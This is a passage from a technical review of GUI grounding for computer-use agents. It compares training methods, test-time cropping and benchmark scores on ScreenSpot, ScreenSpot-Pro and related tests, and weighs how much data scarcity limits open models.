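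The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time. The scores are for ScreenSpot, which covers phones, desktops and the web, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses desktop screenshots.

| Training, always on the same 20,000 examples | ScreenSpot, 3B | ScreenSpot-Pro, 3B | ScreenSpot, 7B | ScreenSpot-Pro, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.5% | 23.9% | 84.7% | 29.0% |
| Supervised | 56.8% | 11.6% | 84.9% | 25.9% |
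| Reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 27.2% | 85.6% | 27.0% |
| The same, plus consistency between views | 84.9% | 27.9% | 89.1% | 30.1% |
| The same, plus cropping and voting at use | 87.3% | 44.3% | 90.1% | 44.4% |

In one study, supervised training halved the smaller model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro. Supervised training on Luo and colleagues' 3,000 examples helped a little, raising the smaller model's score by at most about four points in any category of that test. The model scored 13.8% overall, compared with 25.2% after reinforcement learning. In both studies, the smaller model scored far higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on the same examples.

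The large gains on ScreenSpot-Pro come mostly from the extra looks in the last row, which involve no training. The extra looks added 14 to 16 points, while examples and training added 4 for the smaller model and 1 for the larger. "Data efficient" is therefore a fair description of the ScreenSpot results but not of the ScreenSpot-Pro results.

The comparison with the full UGround data also doesn't isolate the effect of data size. On ScreenSpot's web items, the larger ReGUIDE model hit 91.3% of text targets and 83.5% of icons, while UGround-7B, trained on all 10 million examples, hit 90.9% and 84.0%. UGround-7B started from an older model and processes each screenshot only once before clicking. The similar scores suggest that a newer base model, better training and 32 answers per click can together make up for having 500 times less data, but they don't show how much each contributes.

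More accurate clicks made little difference to the agent's success rate. Lee and colleagues tested ReGUIDE-7B and UGround-7B on steps from Mind2Web's saved pages, with GPT-4o as the planner. ReGUIDE-7B succeeded on 48.7% to 52.0% of the steps, depending on the part of the test, and UGround-7B on 48.1% to 50.7%. This fits Gou and colleagues' finding that most of their agent's failures came from the planner.

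Reported gains from a small dataset also depend on how well the researchers ran the model before training it. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 46.9% on ScreenSpot-v2 according to Zeng and colleagues, 70.4% according to Lee and colleagues and 80.9% according to Xie, Deng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples and reached 85.5%, a gain of 38.6 points over their own starting score and 4.6 over the highest one. Differences in the prompt, image size or coordinate frame could explain the spread in starting scores. If so, much of the 38.6-point gain comes from the model learning what form of answer the test expects.

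### What the shortage does cost

Whether or not missing annotations cause many wrong clicks, the shortage limits what researchers can find out. For example, Fan and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce results that rest on private data, and *GUI-Perturbed* runs into this problem. In its experiments, UI-TARS-1.5 does worse on relational instructions than the general-purpose model it came from, and the paper suggests that supervised training on interface data caused the loss. But the developers of UI-TARS-1.5 have not published its training recipe, so the paper describes the recipe of the earlier UI-TARS instead, and outsiders can't retrace the training to find where the loss happened.

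The second problem is that automatic collection rarely reaches pages that only a logged-in user can open, such as bank accounts and order histories. Fan and colleagues do not report separate results for these pages, and no published test appears to give a hit rate for them. A developer whose agent will work mainly behind a login therefore has to assume that scores from public pages apply to these pages too.

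Crowded web pages lack good tests for a related reason. A screenshot with one labeled target can show that a model missed, but finding out whether crowding caused the miss means removing elements and testing the model again, which requires the page's code. *GUI-Perturbed* could restyle and shrink its pages only because Deng and colleagues had saved complete copies of them for Mind2Web. Even so, it leaves out targets that have duplicates on the page. Desktop software is easier to find checked labels for, covering every element on a screen. The dataset in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) has 3.56 million human-verified elements from 87 desktop applications, about 64 per screenshot.

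WebChain includes the DOM and a box for each visible interactive element, so its test steps could be sorted by how crowded the page is, but Fan and colleagues sorted them by session length. Careful tests are also slow to make. Annotators spent about half an hour on each of OSWorld-G's 564 items, or about 280 hours in all, and that test has no DOM labels.

### Private data and the lead of general-purpose models

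On ordinary screens, private data no longer gives small models a clear advantage. GroundGUI-8B, whose training data is public, scored 95.2% on ScreenSpot-v2, while MAI-UI-8B and Step-GUI-8B, which are the same size but have private training data, scored 95.2% and 95.1%. On harder screens, open models of any size remain far behind the leading general-purpose models. GroundGUI-8B scored 63.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GPT-6 Astra scored about 93%, and the best open systems trailed Claude and GPT models by more than 20 points on average in *PointerBench*.

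The gap may exist because OpenAI and Anthropic have more and better grounding data than anyone has released. If so, the scarcity claim would be right about open models, and the strongest models would prove that enough data fixes the problem. H Company's 89 million clicks show that a much smaller developer could gather data on that scale.

Another explanation is general ability. A larger model has learned more about what icons mean and how software works, knowledge that the rewritten OSWorld-G instructions supplied to smaller models. It can also reason about which element an instruction refers to before it answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 10 points in *PointerBench* from a moderate amount of reasoning, with the same training data. Specialist training adds comparatively little data. *GUI-Perturbed* puts Qwen2.5-VL's training at about 4.1 trillion tokens and the interface training of UI-TARS at about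 50 billion, or roughly 1% as much.

Comparing specialists with general-purpose models can't show which of these explanations is right, because general-purpose models have also been trained on interfaces. Qwen2.5-VL's training data included recorded agent interactions. OpenAI did not publish the data behind Operator, its 2025 agent, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses how many labelled screens, or steps with a stated intent, were used to train its current models. Such examples could make up a larger share of the training data than in any specialist, or almost none of it, and the published scores don't show which.
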